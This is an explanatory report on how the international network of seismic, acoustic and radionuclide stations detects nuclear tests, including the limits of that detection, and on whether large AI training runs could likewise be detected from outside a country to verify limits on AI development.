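# Detecting nuclear tests and AI training runs from a distance: the physical signals each gives off

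## Nuclear test monitoring and AI training runs: the background

Nuclear test monitoring uses distant instruments, often on another continent, to detect nuclear explosions. An explosion shakes the ground, sends low-pitched sound through air and water, and can leak radioactive gas and dust that drift with the wind. These effects cross borders, so a country that tests a bomb cannot stop other countries from measuring them. States have been building a worldwide network of monitoring stations under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty since the late 1990s.

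A training run is the long computation that sets the internal numbers of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The largest runs need buildings full of specialised processors, and the biggest sites can draw as much electricity as a city. People who propose international limits on these runs have to work out how to detect violations, as the negotiators of the nuclear test ban had to.

### The test ban and its monitoring network

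The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. It bans every nuclear explosion, military or otherwise, however small and in every environment, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). The CTBTO is the Vienna organisation that prepares for the treaty's enforcement.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force. It must first be ratified by all 44 named states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the text, and that had nuclear power or research reactors at about that time. Nine of these ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, Russia and China. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the total to 179 of 188 signatories (CTBTO, 2026), but Tonga is not one of the 44, so the legal position did not change. The United States and Russia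 both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

The monitoring system is operating even though the treaty is not yet in force. In November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to have the verification system ready when the treaty enters into force and to operate the stations provisionally until then. This provisional period has lasted about thirty years and cost the equivalent of about $3.1 billion through 2025, around 80 percent of it for verification. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) describes European concern about a flat budget and members that are behind on their payments.

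The International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities in 89 countries when complete: 321 stations and 16 laboratories that help to identify radioactive samples. In 2026, 307 facilities were certified as meeting the Commission's specifications. The network uses four technologies. The planned numbers below come from the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*, and the last column gives the average share of data that certified stations delivered in 2024.

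| Type of station | Planned | What it registers | Data available, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, primary | 50 | Waves through the ground | 88% |
| Seismic, auxiliary | 120 | Waves through the ground | 84% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound through the ocean | 85% |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in air, too low to hear | 98% |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, gases | 96% (particles), 87% (gases) |

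The stations send their data over a closed network to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which processes them and sends both the raw data and the results to the signatory states. Those states judge whether anyone has broken the treaty. A government that distrusts the centre's analysis can use the raw data to do its own.

The network can detect explosions down to about 500 tonnes of TNT, or half a kiloton, according to Floyd (2026), *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*. That is roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Floyd was answering press enquiries about alleged tests on 22 June 2020 with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. He said the system had detected no event that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. This is limited reassurance, since a yield in the hundreds of tonnes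 can fall below the 500-tonne limit.

The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but the network reliably detects only those above a certain size. To address this gap, the treaty provides for on-site inspections, in which an international team searches the suspected area for traces. No state can request one until the treaty enters into force. Until then, inspectors can only practise, as they did during a six-week exercise in Namibia in October and November 2026, for which the CTBTO expected about 250 participants.

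### What a training run is

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. At first the numbers are useless. In training, a computer feeds the model examples, such as passages of text with the next word hidden, and measures how far the output is from the correct answer. It then works out which small change to each number would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this many times with new examples.

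A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of the machine. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of approximately 10²⁵ FLOP for training the most powerful models of 2024.

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs thousands of chips to finish within months. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip for such comparisons, can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a number format common in training. Chips spend part of a real run waiting. If they average 40 percent of the maximum, one H100 would need about 800 years to do 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten thousand would need about a month. A hundred thousand would need about three days, but developers who own that many chips usually train a bigger model instead, so large runs still last weeks or months.

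The chips have to work in step. Each one handles a share of the examples or a part of the model, and before the next adjustment they must exchange results, so the slowest holds up the rest. Hence the need for very fast connections between them, and hence the habit of putting them close together in large data centres, though a developer can also link several sites for one run. The need for such links is among the features that make large-scale training stand out from other work, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verifying AI agreements. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI.)

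Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, is a different activity from training. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, as MIRI points out, so a data centre may switch from one activity to the other, or do both at once in different halls.

### How large the sites are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of the largest sites, defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings that contain specialised AI hardware, share an owner or operator, and stand near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than about 10 km apart). A site's size can be given as electrical power or as computing capacity. Power is measured in megawatts, or millions of watts. Epoch AI's round figure is that 1,000 megawatts, or one gigawatt, is enough for a million American homes, so one megawatt is enough for about a thousand. Computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents,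 the number of H100 chips that would have the same capacity as the chips the site actually holds.

The first five rows of the table list the most powerful sites at the end of November 2026, all in the United States. The sixth row is a large Chinese site, with figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). "IT power" is the capacity the computing hardware needs. Cooling and other overhead add another 20 to 50 percent. The last column is the second divided by the third.

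| Site (owner) | IT power, megawatts | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.84 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 | 0.88 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 170 | 81,000 | 2.10 |

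Power use alone does not reliably indicate computing capacity. Horinger needs two and a half times as much electricity per unit of computing as Colossus 2 because its chips are less efficient. An observer who knew only how much power each site used, and mistook one site's chips for the other's, would misjudge its capacity by that factor.

The figures are also estimates, which Epoch AI makes from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that four in five estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power. The two largest sites differ by less than that factor. The figures measure capacity, and average power use is typically 60 to 80 percent of it. A site's figure also can't be treated as the power used by one training run, because a data centre can split its chips among many jobs and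 users.

The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to nearly fifteen times that number now. Together, these rates imply that computing per watt at the record sites doubles about every two years. The largest project in the early-November ranking, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, which is somewhat behind the ten-month pace. But a site can go from empty land to operation in under two years, so construction may not have started on the site that will hold the record in late 2028. Modern Power Systems reports a forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, that training one leading model could take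 more than four gigawatts by 2030.

The database is far from complete. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. It has since grown to 99 sites, most of them in the United States, where permits are public and companies often announce what they build. Sites are harder to find when their owners want to hide them.

### Why AI agreements raise the question of detection

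Calls for limits on AI development grew much louder in the second half of 2026. In September, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) presented its experts' assessments of a proposed slowdown and of new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The same month, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) called for an outright ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. At the end of November, OpenAI called for shared limits among the leading developers (Faisal, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, 2026).

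Such limits are worth little between rival states if nobody can check them, because a government that holds back while a competitor secretly continues loses ground without becoming safer. Wasil and colleagues therefore expect states to agree more readily to rules they can reliably verify, and they want verification to detect a violation before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. They consider two violations: an unauthorised data centre and an unauthorised training run, such as one above an agreed number of FLOP. The training run is harder to detect from outside because it could take place in a known data centre, whose existence is not evidence of a violation.

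Their ten methods of checking differ most in how much cooperation they need from the suspected country. Satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers need little or none. Inspections need the country's permission, and methods that rely on chips to report their own location or activity need both permission and rules for chip makers. Much of the optimism about verifying AI limits rests on methods that require permission. Auditors, for example, have to be given access, and Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that the development of the most advanced AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

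The test ban is an attractive precedent because its verification system has worked for decades, even though inspections are still not legally available and several of the most important states remain outside the treaty. The system needs countries willing to host monitoring stations, but the country that sets off the explosion does not have to be one of them. If large training runs could also be detected from a distance, states could police a limit on them without first agreeing to open their data centres to each other.

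A signal is any physical effect of an activity that an instrument could register. The background is everything else that registers on the same instrument, natural or man-made. Remote sensing is measurement from outside the watched country or from orbit, without its cooperation. Wasil and colleagues use the term for satellite and aerial observation, but here it also includes measurements from a seismometer across the border. On-site measurement takes place at or inside a facility and needs the host's consent.

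Detection means establishing that a signal is there, and the detection threshold is the smallest source that a given set of instruments registers reliably. Floyd's figure for the monitoring network is 500 tonnes. Discrimination means deciding what kind of source produced the signal. After a seismic station records a tremor, someone must still work out whether it was an earthquake, a mining blast or a bomb. Similarly, a satellite might find a large, warm building full of electronics without showing whether the machines inside are training a model, answering customers' questions or doing something unrelated to AI.

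The question is whether instruments outside a country can detect large training runs as the monitoring network detects nuclear explosions. A training run turns electricity into heat, occupies buildings with conspicuous cooling equipment, loads a power grid, and uses chips that had to be manufactured and shipped. Each of these produces a signal that outsiders might detect. The usefulness of each signal depends on how far away it can be detected, what else produces a similar one, and how small or scattered a run would have to be to escape notice. Signals that can't be detected from outside may be measurable on site, if the host agrees.

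## How an explosion is detected and identified from far away

A one-kiloton nuclear explosion releases 4.184 trillion joules in a small fraction of a second. If the bomb is underground, the heat vaporises the rock around it, and the hot gas drives a pressure pulse outwards. Near the bomb, the pulse crushes and melts rock, which uses up most of the energy. Farther out, the pulse is so weak that the rock only flexes and springs back, and from there the disturbance travels as seismic waves of the same kinds that earthquakes produce. These waves carry only a small part of the bomb's energy, but that energy sets out all at once, so a seismometer thousands of kilometres away registers a sharp arrival rather than a slight, slow rise in the noise.

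### Waves through rock

P-waves (for "primary") arrive first, pushing and pulling the rock along their direction of travel. S-waves ("secondary") travel at about 60 percent of the P-waves' speed and shake the rock from side to side. Surface waves roll along the outside of the Earth. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, which produces strong P-waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which is more effective at producing S-waves and surface waves. Most seismic methods for telling explosions from earthquakes depend on this difference.

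P-waves that travel deep through the Earth lose little strength over distances of about 2,500 to 9,000 kilometres, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), an American expert review of the treaty's technical side. Stations outside a very large country can therefore monitor all of it. Stations within about 1,600 kilometres of an event also receive high-frequency waves that have travelled through the crust. These waves are harder to interpret because the crust varies greatly from place to place, but they reveal smaller events. In many continental areas, using them has improved sensitivity by as much as a factor of ten.

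### From yield to magnitude

Seismologists express the strength of P-waves, corrected for distance, as a body-wave magnitude. The scale is logarithmic, so one unit means ten times the amplitude. For explosions in hard rock at the former Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan and at China's site, Lop Nor, the National Research Council gives this relation:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

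The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the formula gives a one-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 4.45. For 150 kilotons it gives 6.1, the same figure as in the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). The logarithm is multiplied by 0.75 because testers usually bury larger bombs deeper to contain the debris. Below one kiloton they have little reason to dig a shallower shaft, so the Council replaces 0.75 with 1. The logarithm of 0.5 is −0.30, so a 500-tonne explosion at Lop Nor would have a magnitude of 4.15.

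| Test site | 1 kiloton | 500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Kazakhstan, Lop Nor | 4.45 | 4.15 |
| Novaya Zemlya (Russian Arctic) | 4.30 | 4.00 |
| Nevada | 4.05 | 3.75 |

Explosions of the same yield produce different magnitudes at different sites because the rock under Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the rock under Kazakhstan. A magnitude of 3.75 corresponds to 500 tonnes in Nevada but about 200 tonnes in Kazakhstan, so an analyst who doesn't know the local geology can be wrong about the yield by a factor of two or more. Estimates for any one well-studied site differ less. In *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*, Howe, Ekström and Richards (2020) fitted the magnitudes of the Kazakh explosions as 4.55 plus the base-10 logarithm of the yield in kilotonnes, which would give 4.25 for 500 tonnes.

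### Ground noise and arrays of sensors

Surf, wind, traffic and distant earthquakes constantly shake the ground, and a signal has to rise above that noise. One way to compare the two is to express the noise as the magnitude of the smallest event at a given place that a station could still detect. The National Research Council describes such a measurement for Novaya Zemlya on 9 February 1998. The noise level was about 2.9 for a group of sensors in southern Norway and 2.2 for another on the island of Spitsbergen. A 500-tonne explosion at Novaya Zemlya has a magnitude of 4.0, so its waves would have had about 13 times the amplitude needed for detection in Norway and about 60 times on Spitsbergen. Combining four groups of sensors lowered the level to 1.8, though an earthquake in the Sea of Okhotsk, on the far side of Asia, raised it to 3.1 for about ten minutes that day.

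Few places have such good coverage. The Council calculated the smallest event that the whole network would have a 90 percent chance of detecting at three or more stations. In 2007, with 38 primary stations sending data, this was magnitude 3.8 for the entire world and 3.4 for Asia, Europe and North Africa. Magnitude 3.8 corresponds to an explosive yield of 220 tonnes in rock that carries seismic waves well and 560 tonnes in rock that carries them badly. For magnitude 3.4, the yields are 90 and 220 tonnes.

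Other estimates are less favourable. *Performance of the International Monitoring System Seismic Network*, which starts from the measured noise at each station, gives a global average of about magnitude 4.0 for the primary stations alone. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, examined the more than 5,000 events that the International Data Centre listed around Lop Nor between 2003 and 2025. Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a regular proportion, but below about magnitude 4.0 the list has fewer events than that proportion predicts, so the centre must be missing real ones. At Lop Nor, magnitude 4.0 corresponds to about 350 tonnes. Floyd's 500-tonne limit for the network is only modestly higher, which suggests that it is realistic rather than especially cautious.

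Much of the network's sensitivity comes from arrays, which are groups of seismometers spread over an area from a few hundred metres to some 40 kilometres across. A wave from a given direction reaches the sensors with predictable delays, so a computer can shift each record to line up the signals and then add the records together. The signal grows in proportion to the number of sensors, while random noise partly cancels and grows only as the square root of that number. Kitov calculates that 16 sensors improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 4, or 0.6 magnitude units. For explosions below a kiloton, this cuts the smallest detectable yield to a quarter. The real gain is somewhat smaller because the wave does not reach every sensor exactly when theory predicts.

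Arrays work badly when the noise is not random. For minutes after a very large earthquake, waves keep arriving that closely resemble those of a smaller event in the same direction, and adding the records strengthens both sets of waves. Kitov (2026), in *Seismic noise suppression*, writes that this leaves the network effectively blind for several minutes, over an area that can extend thousands of kilometres. Nobody can predict such earthquakes, so a tester could exploit one only by keeping a bomb ready in its shaft and waiting, perhaps for years.

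A newer method compares new signals with old recordings. Two events at nearly the same place produce nearly the same trace at a given station, so a recording of the first can be used as a template to detect the second. In trials at the data centre, this method added 50 to 70 percent to the number of events on the official list. It requires an earlier event within a few kilometres, or some tens of kilometres for distant stations, so it is most useful at old test sites and of little help where no earlier events have been recorded.

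### Finding the place

A single station can estimate its distance from an event by comparing the arrival times of the P- and S-waves. If the S-wave arrives 60 seconds after the P-wave and travels at 60 percent of its speed, the P-wave took about 90 seconds to arrive. At roughly 8 kilometres per second, it travelled about 700 kilometres. An array of sensors also gives the direction, from the order in which the wave reached them.

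Using several stations makes the location more exact. A computer starts with a guess at the event's latitude, longitude, depth and time, and predicts when the P-wave should have reached each station. It then adjusts the guess to reduce the differences between the predicted and recorded times, and repeats this until they stop shrinking. The remaining error comes partly from faint signals, whose exact start is hard to pick out, and partly from imperfect knowledge of the rock the waves passed through. Seismologists correct for the rock using events whose true positions they know.

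The location estimate is usually an ellipse on the map within which the event probably lies. The treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 18 kilometres, and the best models for Europe and Asia locate small events at least that accurately.

### Sound in the ocean and the air

In most of the deep ocean, sound travels slowest at a depth of around a kilometre. Sound that moves above or below this depth bends back towards it, so it stays in a horizontal layer away from the surface and the seabed, where it would lose energy. Because of this sound channel, the network needs only six underwater stations and five seismic stations on islands to cover all the world's oceans. According to the National Research Council, the smallest underwater explosion it can detect is 10 tonnes or less everywhere, and less than one tonne in most of the open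 ocean. This limit is higher near coasts, where land can block the channel, and at high latitudes, where cold polar water may not have one.

An underwater explosion also has a distinctive sound. Its gas bubble swells and shrinks repeatedly as it rises, which produces a regular pattern in the recording, unless the blast was so shallow that the gas broke straight through the surface. The sound covers a wide range of frequencies up to 100 hertz, whereas most earthquakes produce little underwater sound above 30 hertz. These features don't distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one, but the network locates so few purely underwater events each year, only a handful, that analysts can study every one. Background noise is growing, however. In the northeast Pacific, shipping raised deep-ocean noise in part of the stations' frequency band by 10 to 12 decibels over forty years, at least a tenfold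 increase in power.

Explosions in the atmosphere produce infrasound, which is too low to hear and can travel thousands of kilometres. It travels farther with high-altitude winds than against them, so the network's sensitivity changes with the season. With 42 stations working in 2011, the network could detect a one-kiloton explosion over 80 percent of the Earth's surface, and the Council expected this to rise to 90 to 95 percent with all 60 stations. In favourable places, it can detect explosions as small as tens of tonnes. The early automatic processing produced so many false alarms that the data centre sometimes had to shut it down. Underground explosions also produce some infrasound, because the ground above them moves like the skin of a drum, and matching seismic and infrasound signals help to identify a shallow blast.

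### Radioactive gas on the wind

Seismic waves and sound can show that something exploded, but evidence that it was nuclear comes from the debris. Fission splits uranium or plutonium nuclei into lighter ones, many of them radioactive, and an explosion in the open air scatters these as particles and gas. After an underground test, most of this material stays trapped, but xenon can escape because it is a noble gas and hardly reacts with anything. It may burst out through cracks at once, or seep out over weeks or months as changes in air pressure draw it to the surface.

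Four radioactive forms of xenon matter for monitoring. The half-life is the time in which half of the atoms decay.

| Form of xenon | Half-life | Left after 3 days | Left after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9.1 hours | 0.4% | practically none |
| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days | 39% | 1% |
| Xenon-133 | about 5 days | 66% | 14% |
| Xenon-131m | 11.9 days | 84% | 44% |

(The "m" marks a nucleus with surplus energy. The percentages exclude xenon that forms later from other fission products.) These half-lives are useful for detection because some of the gas lasts long enough to cross an ocean, while xenon from old tests has already decayed.

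The wind dilutes the gas enormously before it reaches a station. The National Research Council gives the stations' detection limit as 0.1 to 0.2 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air. A millibecquerel is one decay per thousand seconds, so at that limit an atom decays in each cubic metre about once every one and a half to three hours. If all the gas is xenon-133, that is roughly 60 to 120 atoms among some 10²⁵ molecules of air. A station can measure so little because it collects xenon from a large volume of air before counting decays.

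This sensitivity is enough for explosions in the atmosphere. A calculation for the planned network gave a 97 percent chance, averaged over the globe, of detecting particles from a one-kiloton test within 14 days. For an underground test of that size, the chance was 88 percent if a tenth of the xenon escaped promptly, which a careful tester would try to prevent. The Council judges that in at least half of underground tests of about a kiloton or more, enough xenon may escape to be detected away from the site. The calculation also assumed 39 noble-gas stations. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the network had 32 noble-gas systems at the end of 2025, 26 of them certified, so the real chance is presumably lower. Plumes also stay fairly compact for a week or two, so they can drift between stations. The United States sends aircraft to collect samples where it expects a plume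 to be.

To find where the gas came from, analysts run a weather model backwards. They trace the air sampled at the station back through the recorded winds to map the area it could have passed over on each earlier day. Stations that detected no gas rule out some routes. The errors grow with each day of travel, and the possible source region may be the size of several countries. Seismic data give a much more precise place and time, so analysts also run the model forwards from a suspicious tremor. They simulate a release of gas there and check whether it reaches the station that detected the gas on the day it was detected.

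How much the gas thins out depends on the weather. Kirchner, Gerfen and colleagues (2020) estimated this in *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* using dilution factors from 3,650 simulated releases, one a day for a year at each of ten places.

### Earthquakes, mine blasts and isotope plants

The instruments also pick up many signals unrelated to bombs. One international summary lists more than 600 earthquakes a day. About 21 seismic events a day worldwide have a magnitude of 4.0 or more on the data centre's scale, and the number rises about tenfold each time the threshold is lowered by one unit. By that rule, about 15 events a day are at least as large as a 500-tonne explosion in Kazakhstan, and nearly 40 are at least as large as one in Nevada.

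Depth rules out many seismic events as explosions. An event more than about 10 kilometres down is almost certainly not an explosion, since nobody can place a bomb that deep. Seismologists can measure an earthquake's depth from waves that travel up, bounce off the surface and arrive shortly after the direct P-wave. But many earthquakes are shallow, and depth estimates for small ones are often poor.

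For shallow events, the oldest reliable method compares body waves with surface waves. A shallow earthquake produces much larger surface waves than an explosion with the same body-wave magnitude. Fyen and Ringdal (1993) compared Norwegian array recordings of an earthquake and a large Chinese test in May 1992, which had similar body-wave magnitudes but vastly different surface waves. In October 1993, the surface waves from a smaller Chinese test barely rose above the noise. Their weakness pointed to an explosion, because an earthquake of the same magnitude would have produced visible surface waves. The method failed for an aftershock on 2 October because waves from the main earthquake were still swamping the record an hour later.

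Small events often produce surface waves too weak to measure, so seismologists compare their high-frequency P- and S-waves instead, using stations within about 1,600 kilometres. The most disputed example is a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 on 16 August 1997, which American media reported as having the characteristics of an explosion at Novaya Zemlya. Data from more stations placed it under the Kara Sea, well to the southeast of the test site, and its ratio of P- to S-waves matches those of local earthquakes and clearly differs from those of five past tests. The National Research Council counts fewer than about one such problem event a year. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event close to the Chinese test site were more like those of earlier earthquakes there than those of past tests.

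The ratio is less useful in regions such as the Middle East, where the crust absorbs S-waves more strongly than P-waves. The S-waves that would identify an earthquake can fade before they reach a seismometer. In such regions, seismologists can detect some events that are too small for them to identify.

Mines are a different problem because their blasts are also explosions, and they use several million tonnes of chemical explosives a year. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) points out that a mine normally fires its charges one after another to break the rock efficiently, which leaves a pattern that seismologists can tell from a single large explosion. The time of day can also help identify mining. When Kitov used templates to search three days of data around Lop Nor, he found 30 small events, 20 of them in the same nine hours of the day, and took this as a hint of mining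 and other industry.

Seismometers cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a single chemical explosion of the same size. Only radioactive debris can confirm that an explosion was nuclear, and analysts must distinguish it from background radioactivity, much of which is man-made. Nuclear reactors release radioactive xenon in normal operation, and so do the plants that make isotopes for medical scans.

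The proportions of the four radioactive forms of xenon usually distinguish a reactor from a bomb. A reactor runs for months, so the longer-lived forms build up in its fuel while the short-lived ones decay about as fast as they form. A bomb makes them all in an instant, so its fresh debris is much richer in the short-lived forms. Medical-isotope plants irradiate uranium for only days and process it soon afterwards, so their xenon can have proportions indistinguishable from those of a nuclear explosion, as Kirchner and colleagues note. The proportions also can't be measured if the short-lived forms decay before the air reaches a station.

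The data centre ranks xenon detections from 1 to 5, with 5 the most consistent with a nuclear explosion. According to the National Research Council, a few detections each year reach level 5 even though they come from other sources, such as reactors that produce medical isotopes. The CTBTO calls the xenon background "highly variable" and has run a programme to measure it since 2008, most recently with three transportable detectors in Japan. These measurements help analysts, who can discount a detection if the wind came from a known plant and the amount fits that plant's usual emissions. A real test upwind of such a plant would be harder to recognise.

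Argon-37 might one day help detect underground tests from far away. It forms when neutrons from a bomb strike calcium in the surrounding rock, and its half-life of 35 days leaves more time to find it. Kirchner and colleagues calculated that argon-37 from normal reactor operation is far below the level that cosmic rays maintain in the air, even at moderate distances from the reactor. The network does not yet measure argon-37, which is now used mainly in on-site inspections.

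### North Korea's six tests

These methods can be applied to the six nuclear tests that North Korea has declared. Their body-wave magnitudes were about 4.1 in October 2006, 4.5 in May 2009, between 4.8 and 5.1 in February 2013, January 2016 and September 2016, and about 6.1 in September 2017. North Korea's old, hard rock carries waves well, so the formula for Kazakhstan applies. It gives yields of roughly 450 tonnes for the first test, 1.2 kilotons for the second and 160 kilotons for the last. These estimates are rough because magnitude also depends on the depth of burial. If the explosions were deeply buried, the true yields would be higher.

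The first test was therefore close to the size that the CTBTO now gives as its detection limit, and the network detected it before many of today's stations existed. The later tests were much easier to detect. For the January 2016 test, the data centre's automatic system used data from 27 primary stations in its first detection.

The North Korean tests of 2006 and 2009 were harder to identify than to detect. The data centre automatically sets aside events that look like earthquakes, so that governments can concentrate on the rest. One of its criteria compared surface waves with body waves, and it nearly set both tests aside because their surface waves were almost strong enough, relative to their body waves, to pass for an earthquake's. The method had worked for decades on large Soviet and American tests but nearly failed on small ones at a new site. The member states' experts recommended a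 change, and the centre adopted a new rule in 2010. Neither test escaped notice, since other evidence, including the high-frequency waves at nearby stations, pointed clearly to an explosion. Recordings of the North Korean tests have since given analysts local examples to compare with other events. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) uses the ratio of P- to S-waves to separate the explosions from the small, shallow earthquakes that followed them.

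Radioactive xenon has been detected after some North Korean tests but not others. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada, more than 7,000 kilometres away, measured xenon-133 that weather models traced back to North Korea. The network detected no xenon from the 2009 test, although the explosion was larger. The public evidence that the 2009 explosion was nuclear consists of its size, its location and North Korea's announcement. In April 2013, about 55 days after the third test, a station at Takasaki in Japan measured xenon-133 and xenon-131m. Eleven half-lives of xenon-133 had passed by then and only about one atom in two thousand remained, so the gas must have stayed underground for weeks and then escaped in quantity. The ratio of the two isotopes matched fission at about the time of the test. Without the seismic signal, the detection would have been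 hard to interpret.

### Muffled explosions and the 500-tonne limit

A tester can make a nuclear explosion harder to detect by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. The gas expands before it presses on the walls. If the cavity is big enough, the pressure stays too low to break the rock, and much less energy turns into seismic waves. Kitov estimates that a one-kiloton explosion needs a cavity about 20 metres in radius, or about 33,000 cubic metres in volume.

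The greatest recorded reduction in an explosion's seismic signal is a factor of 70, in a salt dome, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The expected factor in hard rock is 20 to 40. A one-kiloton explosion normally has a magnitude of 4.45. With the salt dome's reduction, it would look like 14 tonnes, with a magnitude of about 2.6. In hard rock, it would look like 25 to 50 tonnes, with a magnitude of about 2.9 to 3.1. All of these reduced magnitudes are below the worldwide network's 90 percent detection limits.

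The National Academies estimate that even with full decoupling, a tester in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America must stay below one kiloton to keep the network's chance of detecting the explosion to 10 percent or less, and even that risk may be too high for the tester. At Novaya Zemlya, which has no thick salt, the nearby arrays would detect muffled explosions of about 100 to 600 tonnes with high confidence. The tester also can't be sure in advance how well the cavity will muffle the explosion. Gas is more likely to leak than after an ordinary test, because the explosion doesn't heat and squeeze the surrounding rock in the same way. Thick salt seals best, but China's past tests at Lop Nor were in granite and other rock. A tester could also try to hide a test among large mine blasts, but the National Research Council judges both this and decoupling hard to carry out except at very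 low yields.

The chance of detecting a test falls gradually as its yield falls, so the network can detect some tests below the 500-tonne limit. The limit also depends on the place. It is about 5 to 15 tonnes for an unmuffled explosion at Novaya Zemlya, and much higher in some remote regions with few stations. Floyd told reporters in April 2026 that his organisation was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. He also said that its analysts had found that two tremors in northern Iran in late 2024, which social media users had called secret tests, were entirely consistent with natural earthquakes. So the network can still help in disputes over alleged small tests, if the signals are clear enough.

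In a second statement on an alleged Chinese test at Lop Nor on 22 June 2020, the CTBTO (2026) reported that its stations had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

The American official who described the alleged test put its magnitude at 2.75. The Lop Nor formula converts that to a yield of about 20 tonnes for a bomb in close contact with the rock, or 400 to 800 tonnes for one in a hard-rock cavity. The second range overlaps with the "hundreds of tons" of the American accusation, but the formula would give the same yields for an earthquake of that magnitude. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, found strong P-waves relative to S-waves, as an explosion would produce. It warned that an earthquake can look like this too, especially when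 only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR concluded, Liang reports, that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

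## The conditions for worldwide detection, tested on reactors and enrichment plants

Worldwide monitoring of nuclear tests works because an explosion comes close to meeting six conditions:

1. The activity cannot take place without a strong release of energy or material.
2. Rock, water, air or space carries the release past the border, to instruments that the watched state does not control.
3. Analysts know the background, and nothing in it imitates the signal.
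4. The signal points to a place and a time.
5. The detection threshold lies below the smallest scale that matters.
6. Suppressing the signal costs a violator more than it gains.

Even a nuclear explosion does not meet the conditions perfectly, since a chemical blast can imitate it and a large cavity can muffle it. The conditions are matters of degree, and the rest of a nuclear weapons programme is a good test of them. Governments have tried to detect such programmes from a distance since the end of the Second World War, with mixed results. At that time, American aircraft sampled the air over Germany for radioactive xenon (Schoeppner 2018, *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*).

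### Strength, range and prior suspicion

A strong release may not travel far. A large reactor gives off as much heat as a small city, but a thermometer across the border would not detect it. The heat is detectable from abroad only as infrared light, which satellites can pick up.

A release that travels far may still be hard to detect. Reactors emit vast numbers of antineutrinos, particles that pass through the Earth almost unhindered. No shielding can stop them and nobody can fake them, as *Nu Tools* (2021) notes, but they pass through detectors just as easily. According to *Exclusion and Verification of Remote Nuclear Reactors* (2022), a tank of about 1,000 tonnes of treated water could rule out a 100-megawatt reactor within 30 kilometres after a year of measurement. The signal weakens with the square of the distance. Ruling out a 30-megawatt reactor 300 kilometres away in the same time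 would take a tank more than 300 times as large, even before allowing for background signals. Göttsche and Glaser (2021), in *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, see no prospect of such long-range detection for the foreseeable future.

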